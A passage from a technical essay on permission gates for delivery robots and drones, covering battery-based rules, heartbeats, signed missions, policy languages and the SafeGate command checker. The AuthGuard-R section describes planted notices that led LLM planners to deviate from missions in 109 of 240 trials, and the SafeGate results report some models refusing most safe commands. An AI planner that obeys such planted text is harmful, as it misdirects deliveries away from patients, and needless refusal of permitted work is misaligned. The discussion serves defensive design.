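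If a drone with a low battery switches off its motors in mid-air, it will crash, and hovering only delays the crash. PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source drone autopilots, therefore let operators choose how a drone responds to a low battery. The options include flying back to the launch point and landing. In PX4, an operator can set the drone to return at one battery level and land where it is at a lower one.

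The right response also depends on the fault. A drone with a low battery but a good position estimate may be able to fly home. A drone that has lost its position estimate can't navigate home, even with a full battery, so it may have to descend where it is. A rule such as "return whenever something is wrong" would not work for the second drone.

A gate that fails closed refuses every request after a fault, so something else has to bring the robot to a safe state. Refusing every request may be enough for the delivery robot, because its wheels stop, but it still shouldn't stop in front of a fire exit. For a drone, the gate has to keep at least one safe action available, and the drone has to begin that action while it still has enough energy to finish.

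### From battery charge to permission

Battery charge is a good example because the calculation is simple, yet the obvious rule for it is poor. The obvious rule is a predicate such as "battery at least 20%". A better one asks whether the drone can carry out the request and still get home:

*energy left ≥ power × (time for the action + time to return + time to land) + reserve*

A hypothetical drone is 600 m from its base. Its battery holds 50 watt-hours (Wh) when full and is at 20%, so it has 10 Wh left. It uses 200 W, flies at 10 m/s and takes 30 s to land. The operator wants 2 Wh in reserve.

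Flying home takes 60 s and landing takes 30 s. At 200 W, those 90 s use 5 Wh. With the reserve, the drone needs 7 Wh, so it can fly home with energy to spare.

Now someone asks the drone to inspect a roof 200 m farther out. The outward flight takes 20 s, the return takes 80 s and the landing takes 30 s. These 130 s use about 7.2 Wh, and the reserve brings the total to 9.2 Wh. The gate can allow the request. For a roof 400 m farther out, the total is 11.4 Wh and the gate should refuse.

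A headwind can make returning home the dangerous choice. If it cuts the drone's return speed to 3 m/s, flying home and landing take 230 s and use about 12.8 Wh, which is more than the battery contains, even counting the reserve. The gate should then direct the drone to a nearby landing place.

Battery age matters too. If the battery holds only 40 Wh when full, a reading of 20% means 8 Wh. The drone can still fly home in calm air, but it can no longer inspect the nearer roof. The predicate "battery at least 20%" gives the same result in all these cases.

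A defender of fixed rules could reply that the operator should set the threshold higher, at 30% or 40%. That would cover most of these situations without an estimate of the wind, but it would also send the drone home early on every short flight. The dilemma is the same as with a single speed cap, except that the live rule here needs several inputs, and an error in any of them could strand the drone.

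### Permissions that come in steps

Engineers have developed several ways to turn readings like these into permissions. With conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, they do most of the work at the design stage, certifying a set of guarantees and attaching conditions to each one. While the system runs, software checks which conditions hold and therefore which guarantees apply.

For the delivery robot, a hypothetical set of conditions might permit 1.0 m/s when the position error is below 0.1 m and the brakes have passed their latest test. It might permit 0.3 m/s when the error is below 0.5 m, and no driving at larger errors. While operating, the robot only chooses among cases that people have already analysed, which should ease concerns about certification. The weakness is that engineers have to think of those cases in advance. A robot with slightly worn brakes and a slightly loose wheel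 may satisfy each condition separately and still be unsafe.

SafeDrones, a research system for drones, estimates the probability of failure by combining readings from parts such as the battery and motors with models of how those parts break down. The drone can change its mission when the risk becomes too high. A combined estimate can catch several small problems that would each pass a separate check. In a hypothetical case with a 4% limit, a warm motor with a 2% chance of failing before the end of the flight and an old battery with a 3% chance would both pass. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, so the drone fails the combined check.

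The 2% and 3% figures are hard to verify. A fixed temperature limit is crude, but a technician can check it against the motor's data sheet. Estimating failure probabilities requires data from many broken motors, and a new robot will have few. Decimal places can make such an estimate look more reliable than it is.

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes an approach called run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex function that engineers can't fully verify. If the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, the monitor switches control to a simpler recovery function. The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, so it has to make the same kind of calculation as in the battery example.

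### When a component goes silent

Some faults stop the readings instead of producing a bad one, as when a program freezes or a network cable comes loose. Robots often detect these faults with a heartbeat, a short message that each component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software that uses heartbeats as one of five safety layers. The software organises work into sessions, each with a goal, a robot and limits. A supervising program monitors heartbeats from the program that runs the session, the AI model that chooses the movements and the software that controls the robot. If a heartbeat is missing or inconsistent, the supervisor handles the timeout, cancels the work, brings the session to a controlled end and records which component failed.

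The heartbeat protects against a failure that checks on individual commands can't detect. AI models often send movements in batches. If the model freezes after sending a batch, the robot may keep carrying it out. Every command may be within the speed limit, but the commands are now dangerous because nothing is watching the results and correcting them. Liu and colleagues use the heartbeat to limit how long a batch remains valid, and to stop a component from keeping control of the robot after its session has become invalid.

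The designer still has to decide how long to wait. Suppose the delivery robot expects a heartbeat every 0.1 s and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the robot stops after one missing heartbeat, it will stop about every 10 seconds for no reason. If it waits for three in a row, it will stop falsely about once every 28 hours of driving. Real networks tend to lose messages in bunches, so the true rate would probably be higher. Waiting for three also means that, at 1.0 m/s, the robot travels roughly 0.3 m before it starts to brake.

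Ending the session doesn't always make the robot safe, either. Liu and colleagues leave the final physical limits to the robot, including collision detection, its own watchdog timers and the emergency stop. This is sensible, because a broken connection may cut the supervisor off from the robot. A drone would also need to be able to land on its own.

Liu and colleagues give little evidence on how well the heartbeat layer works. They describe three safety tests on real robots: rejecting incompatible configurations, catching commands outside the limits and measuring the delay of the emergency stop. They report no figures for any of them, and none involves a lost heartbeat. It is also unclear which robots they tested. They list 19 but mark only six as tested, and they mark the Franka arm, which they call the primary platform, as untested. They acknowledge that the supervisor currently finds updates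 by checking files at intervals, which adds delay, and that it would need to respond faster to violations on real robots.

The case for health readings therefore rests more on engineering logic than on experiments. The logic is strong, since a drone, for example, needs energy to fly home. A binding industrial standard supports the use of scene readings, as does a controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues over thousands of clips. A similar test of health readings would give a gate the same requests on a healthy robot and on one with weak brakes, a hot motor or a poor position estimate, then count the accidents and needless refusals.

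Testing how a robot responds to failing parts is harder than testing how it responds to its surroundings. Researchers can add a person or a ball to a simulated scene in seconds, but reproducing a worn motor realistically requires a good model or a lot of broken hardware. The results are also harder to score, because no robot should punch a person, but the right response to an overheated motor depends on the robot, what it is carrying and how far it is from a safe place to stop.

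## The case for checking who is asking

A delivery robot with good brakes and a full battery can travel down an empty corridor and still take a patient's medicine to the wrong room. It hits nobody on the way, so a gate that checks only the scene and the robot's health would not stop it. The harm comes later, when the medicine isn't at Station 101 or somebody at Station 103 gives it to the wrong patient. Chepuri and Srivastava call the deliberate version of this "safety-compliant mission hijacking". The attacker changes the destination, the package or the use of the robot's sensors, and avoids anything that looks dangerous.

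Preventing this takes both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes what that caller may order the robot to do in a given place and at a given time. A hospital door reader authenticates a pharmacist when it identifies her by her card, and applies an authorisation rule when it opens the pharmacy for her but not the operating theatre.

### A mission the planner can't rewrite

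AuthGuard-R, Chepuri and Srivastava's design, starts by turning the operator's request into a form with fixed fields. A language model may suggest the entries, but the operator has to read and confirm them before signing the form with a private key. For example, the operator does not sign a request to "Bring the package to the office" until the form identifies one package and one office.

For the hospital errand, the main fields would look roughly like this:

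| Field | Entry for the medicine delivery |
|---|---|
| Robot | The identifier of one delivery robot |
| Actions and tools | Drive, carry, use obstacle sensors (but not record video) |
| Object | One medicine package |
| Places | The pharmacy desk, the public corridor and Station 101 |
| Limits and conditions | For example, a maximum speed |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Nonce | A number that no other mission uses |
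| Approvals | Who else must agree to risky steps |

The signature covers the whole form, so changing "101" to "103" afterwards makes it invalid.

When the planner proposes a step, the authorisation check first verifies the operator's certificate and signature. It makes sure that the mission hasn't expired, then looks it up in a register of completed and cancelled missions. Next it compares the robot named in the mission with the robot it is running on. Finally, it checks whether the step falls within the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. If the step needs another person's approval, the authorisation check requests it. If anything else fails, it refuses the step.

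The mission names one robot because the same command can have very different effects on different machines. "Move object" may be harmless on a small service robot but dangerous on an industrial arm. The gate has to get the robot's identity from a trusted local source, such as a device certificate, because an attacker could change a name sent over the network.

An expiry time doesn't stop somebody from reusing a mission before it expires. If the robot delivers the package at 14:00, somebody could submit the same mission again at 14:10. The register blocks this by marking the mission as completed. A nonce alone can't block it, because the robot has to remember which nonces it has already seen. If the register is restored from an old copy after a crash, a used mission could become valid again.

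### Who may fill in each field

A language model receives orders and observations as a single block of text, which makes the printed notice that Station 101 has closed a problem. AuthGuard-R keeps orders and observations apart by labelling each value with its source: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or language model. The label does not show whether the value is true.

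Each field accepts values only from certain sources. An authenticated operator or supervisor can set the destination, choose the object or permit recording. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text in camera images, overheard speech, documents and the model's own output can describe the world or suggest a step, but they can't change what the mission permits.

Giving the planner's whole input a single trust score would be simpler but would work badly here, because the same input can contain a genuine order, the text of a planted notice and the model's own explanation. Any score high enough to let the order through would also let the notice through.

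These rules apply even if the notice is genuine. If Station 101 has closed, the robot can stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new mission for Station 103. This causes a delay, which could be long if the operator is busy.

Authorisation is separate from the check on physical safety, and the robot acts only if both pass:

*execute = authorised(action, mission, state, time) AND safe(action, state)*

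Each check records its own reason for refusing, which makes the log easier to investigate.

### 109 refusals out of 109

Chepuri and Srivastava also present a framework for generating attacks on this kind of system. In their preliminary test, they ran 240 trials in which a language model planner received a mission and misleading text from a source with no authority to change the mission. The planners followed the misleading text in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. The planners produced no unauthorised action in the other 131 trials, so Chepuri and Srivastava did not count them as successes for AuthGuard-R.

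Of the two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the deviation in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, did so in 86 of 120. In 17 of its 23 cases, Claude chose the wrong object, a mistake that no check on speed or distance would catch. The gate did equally well with both planners, even though Qwen was misled nearly four times as often, which is a good argument for keeping authorisation out of the planner.

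The experiment used no robot, real or simulated. The planners produced actions as data, and the gate compared those actions with the signed missions. If the trusted parts work, the gate must reject an action that names Station 103 when the mission names Station 101. So the 109 rejections mostly confirm that the software implements its rules, as the perfect AEROS score did.

During the Claude trials, the gate accepted a return to base because the mission mistakenly left out the condition that the battery had to be low. When Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The software had correctly enforced a badly written mission, and a hospital that writes thousands of missions will write some bad ones.

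There is much less evidence on needless refusals. A separate test used 11 unauthorised actions and 7 legitimate ones, all written by hand. AuthGuard-R judged all 18 correctly. The physical-safety check alone let through all 11 unauthorised actions, which was inevitable because the researchers had chosen physically safe ones. With only seven legitimate actions in the test, a gate that wrongly refused one in ten legitimate actions would still accept all seven about 48% of the time.

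The proofs cover an attacker who fully controls the planner and knows how the gate works. They assume this attacker has not stolen the operator's signing key, tampered with the gate, its clock or its register, or corrupted the software that estimates the robot's state. They also assume nobody can send commands to the controller without going through the gate. The proofs do not cover an authorised operator who deliberately signs a harmful mission, or attacks that cut the gate's power or flood its network.

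These assumptions are reasonable for a proof, but some are hard for a hospital to meet. A stolen key or a false reading from an authenticated sensor would defeat the gate without a forged signature.

### Limits set by the caller

Signing a detailed form is a lot of work for a simple job. In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) describe a coarser control for AI agents that use software tools. Each action has an impact level of 0 for reading, 1 for changing or 2 for deleting something. Whoever starts the task sets a ceiling on the same scale, from "observe" through "operate" to "override". The language model can't set or raise the ceiling.

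An action passes if the tool is on an allowlist, an outside service approves the request, and

*impact ≤ the lower of the caller's ceiling and the tool's own cap*

Suppose a hospital assigns an impact of 0 to checking the battery, 1 to driving and 2 to opening a locked medicine drawer. A monitoring program with a ceiling of 0 could check the battery but not move the robot. A porter with a ceiling of 1 could send the robot on an errand but not open the drawer. Even if a notice on the wall led the planner to request the drawer, the gate would still block the request.

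The ceiling wouldn't prevent the delivery to the wrong station, because driving to Station 103 has the same impact as driving to Station 101. KAIJU leaves such distinctions to the outside service, which receives the action, its details and the caller's identity. In one example, the service refuses a navigation request because the destination is outside authorised airspace. If the service doesn't respond, the gate refuses the action. A hospital using KAIJU would still need to store the details of each errand where the service could check them, so some form-filling would remain.

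KAIJU also hides the reason for a refusal from the model, reporting only that a step failed. Guerin and Guerin do this to stop a manipulated model from testing the gate until it finds a gap. ROSClaw instead returns the reason so that the model can plan again. Hiding the reason seems better against an attacker, although repeated failures still reveal something about the rules. It is worse for a planner that has not been manipulated and only needs to ask for a supervisor's approval.

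Guerin and Guerin tested KAIJU on computer tasks such as web research and calculations, not on robots. They measured how quickly and how well it completed the tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally verified the gate. The design is a sensible way to limit a caller's authority, but the tests provide little evidence of how well it resists attacks.

### Permission for one robot at one site

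A caller can be entitled to make a request that this robot shouldn't carry out. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, give the example of a care-home resident who says, "Give me my insulin." The robot should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange. Confirming the resident's identity wouldn't change this, because giving medication is outside the robot's permitted work.

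Under Eide and Holt's proposed scheme, Levels of Earned Autonomy, each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. They use the phrase "capability is not permission" to mean that a robot with permission to carry meals in a care home doesn't automatically have permission to carry them in a private house, even though it is physically able to.

Each grant starts as provisional and becomes earned after enough supervised work. A minor injury or near miss suspends it automatically, and a serious injury revokes it. A gate that used the grant as a live input would then block that kind of task, even if a pharmacist had signed a valid mission.

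For a robot working fairly independently near care-home residents, Eide and Holt propose at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. This is a weak test of such a low rate. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate would still pass a 400-hour test about 41% of the time. It might then fail one of the scheme's other requirements, such as using fallback procedures correctly at least 98% of the time. Eide and Holt say the thresholds are proposals rather than tested values, and no standards body has adopted the scheme.

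The scheme also doesn't authenticate individual requests. A hospital could use it to confirm that a robot may deliver medicine on the second floor, but would need something like AuthGuard-R or KAIJU to decide who may request a particular delivery.

### What a certificate establishes

On robots that run ROS 2, engineers can authenticate programs with SROS 2, a set of tools for securing the messages that programs exchange. According to the ROS 2 documentation, each "enclave" (one or more programs that share an identity) has a private key and a certificate. Other programs accept the certificate if a certificate authority they trust has signed it. A separate signed file specifies what the enclave may do on the network.

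A valid certificate shows that the other party holds the enclave's key. With security switched on, the programs can also detect whether anyone has altered a message in transit. Neither check shows which person wanted the action or whether it is a good idea. A planner acting on a false notice can still send authenticated commands to drive to Station 103.

A hospital also needs a way to connect people with programs, and OSRF describes one in its guide to RMF, software for managing robots. A user logs in to a web dashboard and receives a signed token containing their role. The server runs a separate secured ROS 2 program for each role and gives the user access to the matching one. Two pharmacists would therefore use the same program, and the gate couldn't tell them apart by its certificate. If the gate's decision depends on which pharmacist is asking, the server has to pass on the pharmacist's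 identity in a form the gate can verify.

SROS 2 is also easy to misconfigure. Security is off by default, and even when it is on, a wrongly configured program will start without protection unless the operator selects strict enforcement. In the simplest setup, every program can share one enclave, according to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*. The planner would then have the same network permissions as the gate and might be able to command the motors directly. It is safer to give the planner its own enclave, without permission to send motion commands.

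The certificate authority's private key needs even more care, because anyone who has it can add programs and change their permissions. The robot doesn't need this key to run, so the hospital can store it offline. In the tutorial, the authority's own certificate lasts ten years. That may suit a certificate used to verify identities across a whole fleet, but permission for a medicine run should end that afternoon.

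### Stops, overrides and shared logins

Nobody should have to log in to stop a robot that is about to hit someone. A password would be a far worse obstacle than a protective collar, and European Commission guidance under the 2006 Machinery Directive doesn't allow even a collar to make an emergency stop harder to reach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) repeals that directive.

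Letting anyone stop the robot is usually much better than making a bystander prove their identity first, even though a prankster could delay the medicine. The hospital can still require an authorised person to restart the robot. It can also treat a physical button differently from a message, because only somebody beside the robot can press the button. Chepuri and Srivastava count false warnings that keep a robot stopped as an attack, and such warnings could come from anywhere.

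Some emergencies require the robot to move. AuthGuard-R lets a hospital authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as releasing a dangerous force, going to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. These actions have their own narrow conditions, so the robot doesn't need a new signed mission to release someone's trapped hand, for example.

But no list will cover every case. A nurse may urgently need a drug while the pharmacist who normally signs missions is unavailable. The standard solution in security engineering is an override that only certain roles can use. The security standard IEC 62443 lists "supervisor override" and "dual approval" as enhancements to ordinary authorisation, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for industrial control software. The table marks the software as failing both, so a hospital can't assume that a commercial product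 includes them.

AuthGuard-R requires more approvals for riskier actions. Driving in a public corridor may need only the operator's approval, entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's, and disabling a safety interlock may need several people's. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for supervisors to take longer than the cryptography, which makes multiple approvals poorly suited to an urgent delivery. Giving one senior nurse a short-lived override would be quicker. The override should relax only the authorisation check, so that the nurse can redirect the robot but can't make it ignore a patient in its path.

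Shared accounts are a more ordinary problem. If a ward's nurses all use one login, a valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the account approved the mission. The gate can still enforce limits on what nurses may order, but it can't apply a limit to one nurse, and removing one person's access means changing the login for everyone. AuthGuard-R's log makes later tampering detectable, but it can't show which nurse approved a mission because the system never recorded the name.

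Signatures don't help much if the permission is too broad. A mission for one package and one station permits only one delivery, but a mission that covers any of 20 packages and any of 30 rooms permits 600 different deliveries, and a misled planner could choose any of them without breaking a rule. Narrow missions are safer, but they require more signatures, and a pharmacist who has to approve 100 forms a day may stop reading them.

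Under Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the hospital could let its scheduling software sign routine missions instead of the pharmacist. This would save the pharmacist's time, but the scheduler would need its own limits on what it may sign. Policy languages can express those limits using attributes such as a caller's role, ward and shift, but somebody still has to decide which packages may go to which rooms.

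## How a context-dependent rule is written and evaluated

Computer-security engineers wrote context-dependent rules long before anyone needed them for robots. One of their main methods is attribute-based access control. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it for NIST, the US government's standards agency.

An attribute is a name with a value, such as "role: nurse". When a request arrives, the software looks up attributes of the caller, the action, the target and the environment. It then evaluates a Boolean rule, which joins conditions with AND, OR and NOT and is either true or false. In one of the guide's examples, any nurse practitioner in a cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gains access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, so nobody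 has to list the nurses individually.

For a delivery robot, the target is the robot, so its battery charge and the age of its position reading are target attributes. The people nearby and the time of day are environment attributes.

Older systems usually check a list of names or a role. Hu and colleagues treat these as special cases that use a single attribute, and they warn that roles work badly when circumstances change. A hospital that used only roles would need one for "nurse whose robot is charged and has nobody near it" and another for "nurse whose robot is charged and has somebody near it". The guide's term for this growth in the number of roles is "role explosion". The hospital would also have to move nurses between roles every few seconds.

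Attribute-based access control either grants or denies a request. That is enough for opening a file, but a robot's safety gate may also need to allow a movement at a lower speed.

### A policy for the delivery robot

The policy below is an illustration, and its numbers are not recommendations for a real hospital. The robot may drive only if every condition in the first line is true:

*may drive = (caller is a nurse or porter) AND (battery ≥ 20%) AND (position reading ≤ 200 ms old)*

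*speed = the lowest of the requested speed, the current cap and 1.2 m/s*

The current speed cap is 0.3 m/s if a person is within 2 m and 1.0 m/s otherwise. The gate blocks drive requests if any reading is missing, but passes stop requests without any checks.

| Request | Caller | Battery | Position age | Nearest person | Verdict | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive at 1.0 m/s | Nurse | 64% | 80 ms | 6 m | Allow | OK |
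| Drive at 1.0 m/s | Porter | 64% | 80 ms | 1.5 m | Limit to 0.3 m/s | PERSON_NEAR |
| Drive at 1.0 m/s | Nurse | Missing | 80 ms | 6 m | Refuse | BATTERY_MISSING |
| Drive at 1.0 m/s | Unknown | 64% | 80 ms | 6 m | Refuse | CALLER_UNKNOWN |
| Stop | Unknown | Missing | 900 ms | 1.5 m | Allow | STOP |

The outer limit of 1.2 m/s changes nothing in the table because the cap is always lower. But if an administrator mistakenly types 10 instead of 1.0 as the cap, the outer limit still prevents the robot from exceeding 1.2 m/s, provided the administrator can't edit that limit on the same screen.

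Limiting works for speed because the robot can still complete its errand when it drives down the corridor more slowly, with less risk. There is no comparable intermediate response to an unknown caller. The planner must also account for the limit, since the medicine may arrive late. Slowing down can occasionally add risk, for example when the robot is halfway through a closing lift door.

The policy can't protect people by itself because it never requires the robot to stop, however close someone is. With the braking figures from the earlier separation example, a robot at 0.3 m/s needs about 0.55 m between itself and a person walking towards it. The hospital would have to add a stopping distance to the policy or use a safety-rated scanner below the gate. The hospital would also need the signed mission, because this policy would let a porter send the medicine to the wrong station.

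### Units and timestamps

A wrong unit can defeat the policy without causing an error. If the scanner reports 1,500 mm and the gate compares 1,500 with 2, the gate acts as if nobody is within 2 m, and the robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards somebody 1.5 m away. People would notice a mistake that stops the robot much sooner. For example, if the battery reports 64% as 0.64, the gate compares 0.64 with 20 and blocks every trip. Each input should therefore carry its unit, and the gate should reject any input with an unexpected unit.

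The policy also fails to set an age limit for any reading except position. In the separation example, the robot needed 1.09 m of separation at 1.0 m/s, and the robot and the person approached each other at 2.6 m/s. If the scanner measures somebody just over 2 m away, the distance shrinks to 1.09 m in 0.35 s, so the robot can't rely on an older distance reading to move at 1.0 m/s. A battery reading could be a minute old without much risk.

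The gate should also reject readings with timestamps in the future. Such a reading has a negative age, so it passes the test "at most 200 ms old". If the sensor's clock is a minute fast and the sensor freezes, its last reading will keep passing for another minute.

Hu and colleagues describe a more elaborate option in which each attribute gets a score that could combine confidence in its source, its freshness and how often somebody validates it. This may suit personnel records, but separate limits on each factor are safer for a robot, because in a combined score, high confidence in a scanner could make up for a reading that is two seconds old.

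### When two rules disagree

Engineers can write policies like this in ordinary code, but many use a policy language, which keeps the rules separate from the program that enforces them. Options include XACML, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which settle conflicts between rules differently.

OASIS's standard *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) lists several methods for combining the rules in a policy, and the policy's author chooses which to use. Under "deny-overrides", one refusal overrides any number of permissions, and "permit-overrides" does the reverse. "First-applicable" uses the first rule that applies, so the order matters. If "nurses may drive" comes before "refuse when the battery is below 20%", a nurse can still drive the robot when the battery is below 20%. A committee draft, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL)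 Version 1.0* (2026), keeps these methods but no longer ties the language to XML.

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, fixes how rules combine. Any "forbid" rule that applies overrides every "permit" rule, and a request that no permit rule covers is refused by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that it proved both properties with automated reasoning, and also proved that the order of the rules makes no difference. These properties suit a safety gate because a hospital can add a forbid rule for a wet corridor without checking it against every existing permission.

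In Open Policy Agent, a rule can return a number such as a speed cap. If one statement sets the cap at 1.0 m/s and another sets it at 0.3 m/s for the same request, the result is an error, as Styra's *eval_conflict_error* explains. Whoever writes the policy has to state explicitly that the lower cap applies.

XACML can express a speed limit as an "obligation", an instruction attached to a permission. The component that enforces the decision may grant access only if it understands the obligation and can carry it out. This requirement makes sense for robots too, because a controller that ignored "at most 0.3 m/s" would turn a limited permission into a full one.

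### When a reading is missing

Here are two ways to write the battery condition in Cedar:

- Permit driving when the battery is at least 20%.
- Permit driving. Forbid driving when the battery is below 20%.

The two versions give the same verdict whenever there is a battery reading. If the reading is missing, the battery condition causes an error and Cedar skips the whole rule. In the first version, this removes the only permission, so the gate refuses. In the second, it removes the prohibition, so the robot drives. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a practitioner's blog post, shows the same problem with a rule meant to keep outsiders away from a network's administration system.

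Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when a rule has an error, but decided against it because a mistake in one new rule could make an application with 100 working rules suddenly refuse everything. Their reasoning is fair for a photo-sharing website, where a needless refusal may be as bad as a wrong permission. It is less convincing for a robot near patients, though a typing error that stopped every robot in a hospital would also be a serious problem.

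In the source code for Cedar 4.11.0, skipping a policy that causes an error is still the only error-handling mode. Cedar returns a list of errors with each verdict, so the gate can work around this by refusing the request whenever the list isn't empty. Engineers can also describe the expected inputs in a schema, which lets Cedar warn them about an optional value before anyone uses the policy.

XACML has a similar problem. By default, it treats a missing value as an empty collection, so a rule that checks for a low battery doesn't apply when the battery reading is missing. If the rule's author marks the value as required, a missing reading produces the verdict "Indeterminate" instead. The outcome then depends on the enforcing component. OASIS defines a "deny-biased" type that refuses the request, a "permit-biased" type that allows it, and a basic type whose behaviour is left undefined. A robot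 should use required values and the deny-biased type.

In Open Policy Agent, a permission that relies on a missing field is undefined, neither true nor false. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows how to avoid this by making the permission false by default.

A refusal caused by a missing reading should have its own reason code. The planner can usefully retry shortly after BATTERY_MISSING, but not after CALLER_UNKNOWN. A clear distinction might have prevented some of the failures in the ROSClaw tests, where models kept repeating blocked commands. XACML can also name the missing values so that the requesting software can supply them and try again, though it allows the decision software to withhold the names for security reasons.

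### Why a stop needs no permission

Failing closed, which means refusing a request when needed information is missing, is usually right for a request to drive because it only causes a delay. But if the gate also refused a request to stop when the battery level was unknown, a robot moving towards a patient would keep going.

A gate that refuses requests when a reading is missing can also prevent the robot from slowing down. Suppose the robot is driving at 1.0 m/s and the planner requests 0.3 m/s just as the battery reading disappears. If the gate refuses, the controller may continue at 1.0 m/s. The gate should therefore pass requests that only reduce the robot's speed, even when it can't verify anything else.

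Refusing a new request doesn't cancel the previous one. The controller therefore needs a time limit on each command, so that the robot stops if no valid command replaces it. A stop request sent through the gate will fail if the gate has crashed, so the emergency stop needs its own route through the safety-rated layer.

### Checking again during the drive

The table treats each decision as a single event, but conditions can change before the robot reaches the end of the corridor. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extended access control to handle such changes. Under usage control, the software keeps checking the policy during the access and can withdraw permission partway through. The model also covers attributes that the access itself changes, such as battery charge, which falls as the robot drives.

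Withdrawing permission from a person reading a file takes effect almost at once, whereas a robot needs time and distance to stop. If the gate checks ten times a second, a robot at 1.0 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s get 0.26 m closer between checks. The separation distance has to include that. (Some gates also confirm just before execution that the record they used is still the latest version.)

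Some conditions should have different limits for starting a drive and for continuing it. For example, the gate could reasonably require 20% battery to start an errand and 10% to continue, which leaves enough charge to finish the errand or pull over. If it required 20% throughout, a robot that left with 21% might stop in the middle of the corridor.

Distance readings vary slightly, so a person standing 2 m away may appear at 1.98 m, then 2.01 m, then 1.99 m. A robot that checks the rule against every reading would keep switching between 0.3 and 1.0 m/s. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one threshold to tighten a limit and another to relax it. The robot might slow down as soon as somebody is within 2 m but speed up again only when they are more than 2.3 m away.

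The drawback is that the gate can no longer set the cap from the current readings alone. With a person at 2.1 m, the correct cap depends on whether they were closer a moment ago. An auditor therefore needs to know which cap was in force as well as the readings.

### SafeGate's contracts

In the cases described so far, the policy's author knew in advance which readings matter. That is harder to know when people give a household robot orders in ordinary language. SafeGate, a system by Obi and colleagues, checks a command before the robot plans how to carry it out, and produces a separate set of conditions for each command.

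A language model first reads the command, along with descriptions of the scene, the person the robot is serving and the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards in the command alone, then in the command as carried out in that place, then in the command as carried out for that person. At each level it considers four types of hazard:

- physical injury or damage
- psychological harm, such as fear or loss of privacy
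- operational problems, where the task exceeds what the robot can do safely
- consequences that remain after the task, such as a box left where someone may trip

The model must also list important facts that it doesn't know, such as the daughter's age in the hot-coffee command.

SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library that Obi and colleagues wrote, based on a safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains the conditions that would prevent the harm. A deterministic procedure then chooses one of three verdicts. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, as with an order to throw a knife at someone. It defers to a human if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing, if it's unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, or if the model's confidence about a critical hazard is low. Otherwise, it authorises the command.

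If the model omits a hazard from its list, it may be that none of SafeGate's reasons to reject or defer the command apply, in which case SafeGate authorises it by default. Cedar refuses by default, but SafeGate couldn't simply do the same, because a harmless command may also produce an empty list of hazards and would then be refused.

If no template covers a hazard, the user has to add one, rather than just answer a question. This is cautious but can be impractical for a busy nurse, who is not well placed to write formal safety conditions.

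For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the matching templates into a Task Safety Contract. An invented contract for the coffee might contain these conditions:

| Part of the contract | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Must be true throughout the task | The cup has its lid on |
| Guard | Must be true before a particular action | Before handing over the cup, the robot has confirmed that the recipient is an adult |
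| Abort condition | Stops the robot if it ever becomes true | A child is within 0.5 m of the cup |

The planner receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan. A verifier then works through the plan without moving the robot. It tracks where the robot and objects would be after each action, which objects are hot or sharp, which doors are open and how close people are. If the plan breaks the contract and a set number of repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the command.

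Obi and colleagues check the constraints with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. They don't say which conditions they give it, and the step-by-step check they describe doesn't obviously need a solver.

While the robot is working, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, then the invariants and abort conditions after it. A violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects all later actions, so the planner can't override the halt. However, the monitor doesn't check the contract during an action. If the plan treats the 60 m corridor as a single drive at 1.0 m/s, a minute passes between checks. A moving robot needs the continuous checking that Park and Sandhu describe.

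### What the SafeGate tests measured

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate, up to the verdict, on 230 written commands involving manipulation, navigation and assistance. SafeGate used GPT-4o as its language model. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the commands directly. They also tested SELP, which checks a robot's plans against logical constraints, and RoboGuard, another guardrail for robots that use language models.

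The table converts their percentages into numbers of commands. (The percentages fit 229 commands rather than 230, a discrepancy too small to affect the results.)

| System | Safe commands authorised (out of 83) | Unsafe commands authorised (out of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred (out of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
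| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate wrongly blocked 6 of the 83 safe commands (about 7%), rejecting two outright and asking for human input on the other four. At that rate, a hospital robot making 980 harmless trips a month would have about 71 blocked or delayed.

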